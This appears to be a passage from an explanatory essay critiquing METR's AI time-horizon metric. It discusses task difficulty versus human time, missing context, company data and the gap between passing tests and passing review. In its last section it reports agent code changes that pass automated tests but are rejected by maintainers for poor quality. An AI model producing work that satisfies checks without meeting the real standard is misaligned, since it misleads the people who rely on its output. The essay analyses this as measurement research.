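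METR compares different tasks rather than longer versions of the same task, so its curve doesn't isolate the effect of length. A two-minute task might involve recalling a fact, while an eight-hour task might require training a model or finding a flaw in a complex program. The longer task may require rarer knowledge as well as more work. Human time is a useful measure of difficulty only if whatever makes a task slow for people also makes it hard for agents.

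Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and compared it with the time humans take. Difficulty generally increased with human time, but it barely rose between two and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian also cite studies of video understanding and of a wide range of office work in which human time predicted success poorly.

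METR tries not to define a task's length by the amount of work alone. It wouldn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its example of a long task is repairing a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. Such tasks involve both more work and longer chains of dependent steps, so either could explain a lower success rate.

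The people METR times also have less context than an employee would, because they have never seen the code before. A two-hour task is therefore closer to what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who works on the project every day might need 30 minutes. An agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of that person's work, which also depends on earlier conversations and unwritten rules that the agent would lack.

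A comparison with data from AI companies suggests that the difference could be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on internal use of their models. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Naam takes these horizons from a conversion of another index rather than from METR measurements, and the companies' tasks and definitions of success differ from METR's.

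### Passing the tests and passing review

METR's tasks have clear criteria that a program can check. Code in real projects also needs to be easy for others to read and maintain, which FrontierCode's criteria are meant to capture. METR compared the two standards and found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that in METR's research on SWE-bench, human maintainers rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, for reasons such as poor code quality and broken project conventions. At that rate, an agent that passes the tests on 60% of tasks might produce acceptable changes for only about 30%.

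Counting only work that maintainers would accept could drastically shorten a time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, no agent's acceptance rate could exceed 50%, so even an agent that passed every test would have no 80% horizon. But this reasoning extends a result about repairs in established projects to very different tasks, some of which only need a correct number or a trained model.

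A rejected change may also be close to a good solution. Maintainers often send back changes written by people, who then revise them, whereas a benchmark run ends with the first submission. To find out how much of the gap is specific to AI, researchers need to have maintainers review human and agent changes without knowing which is which, and let both the people and the agents respond to comments.
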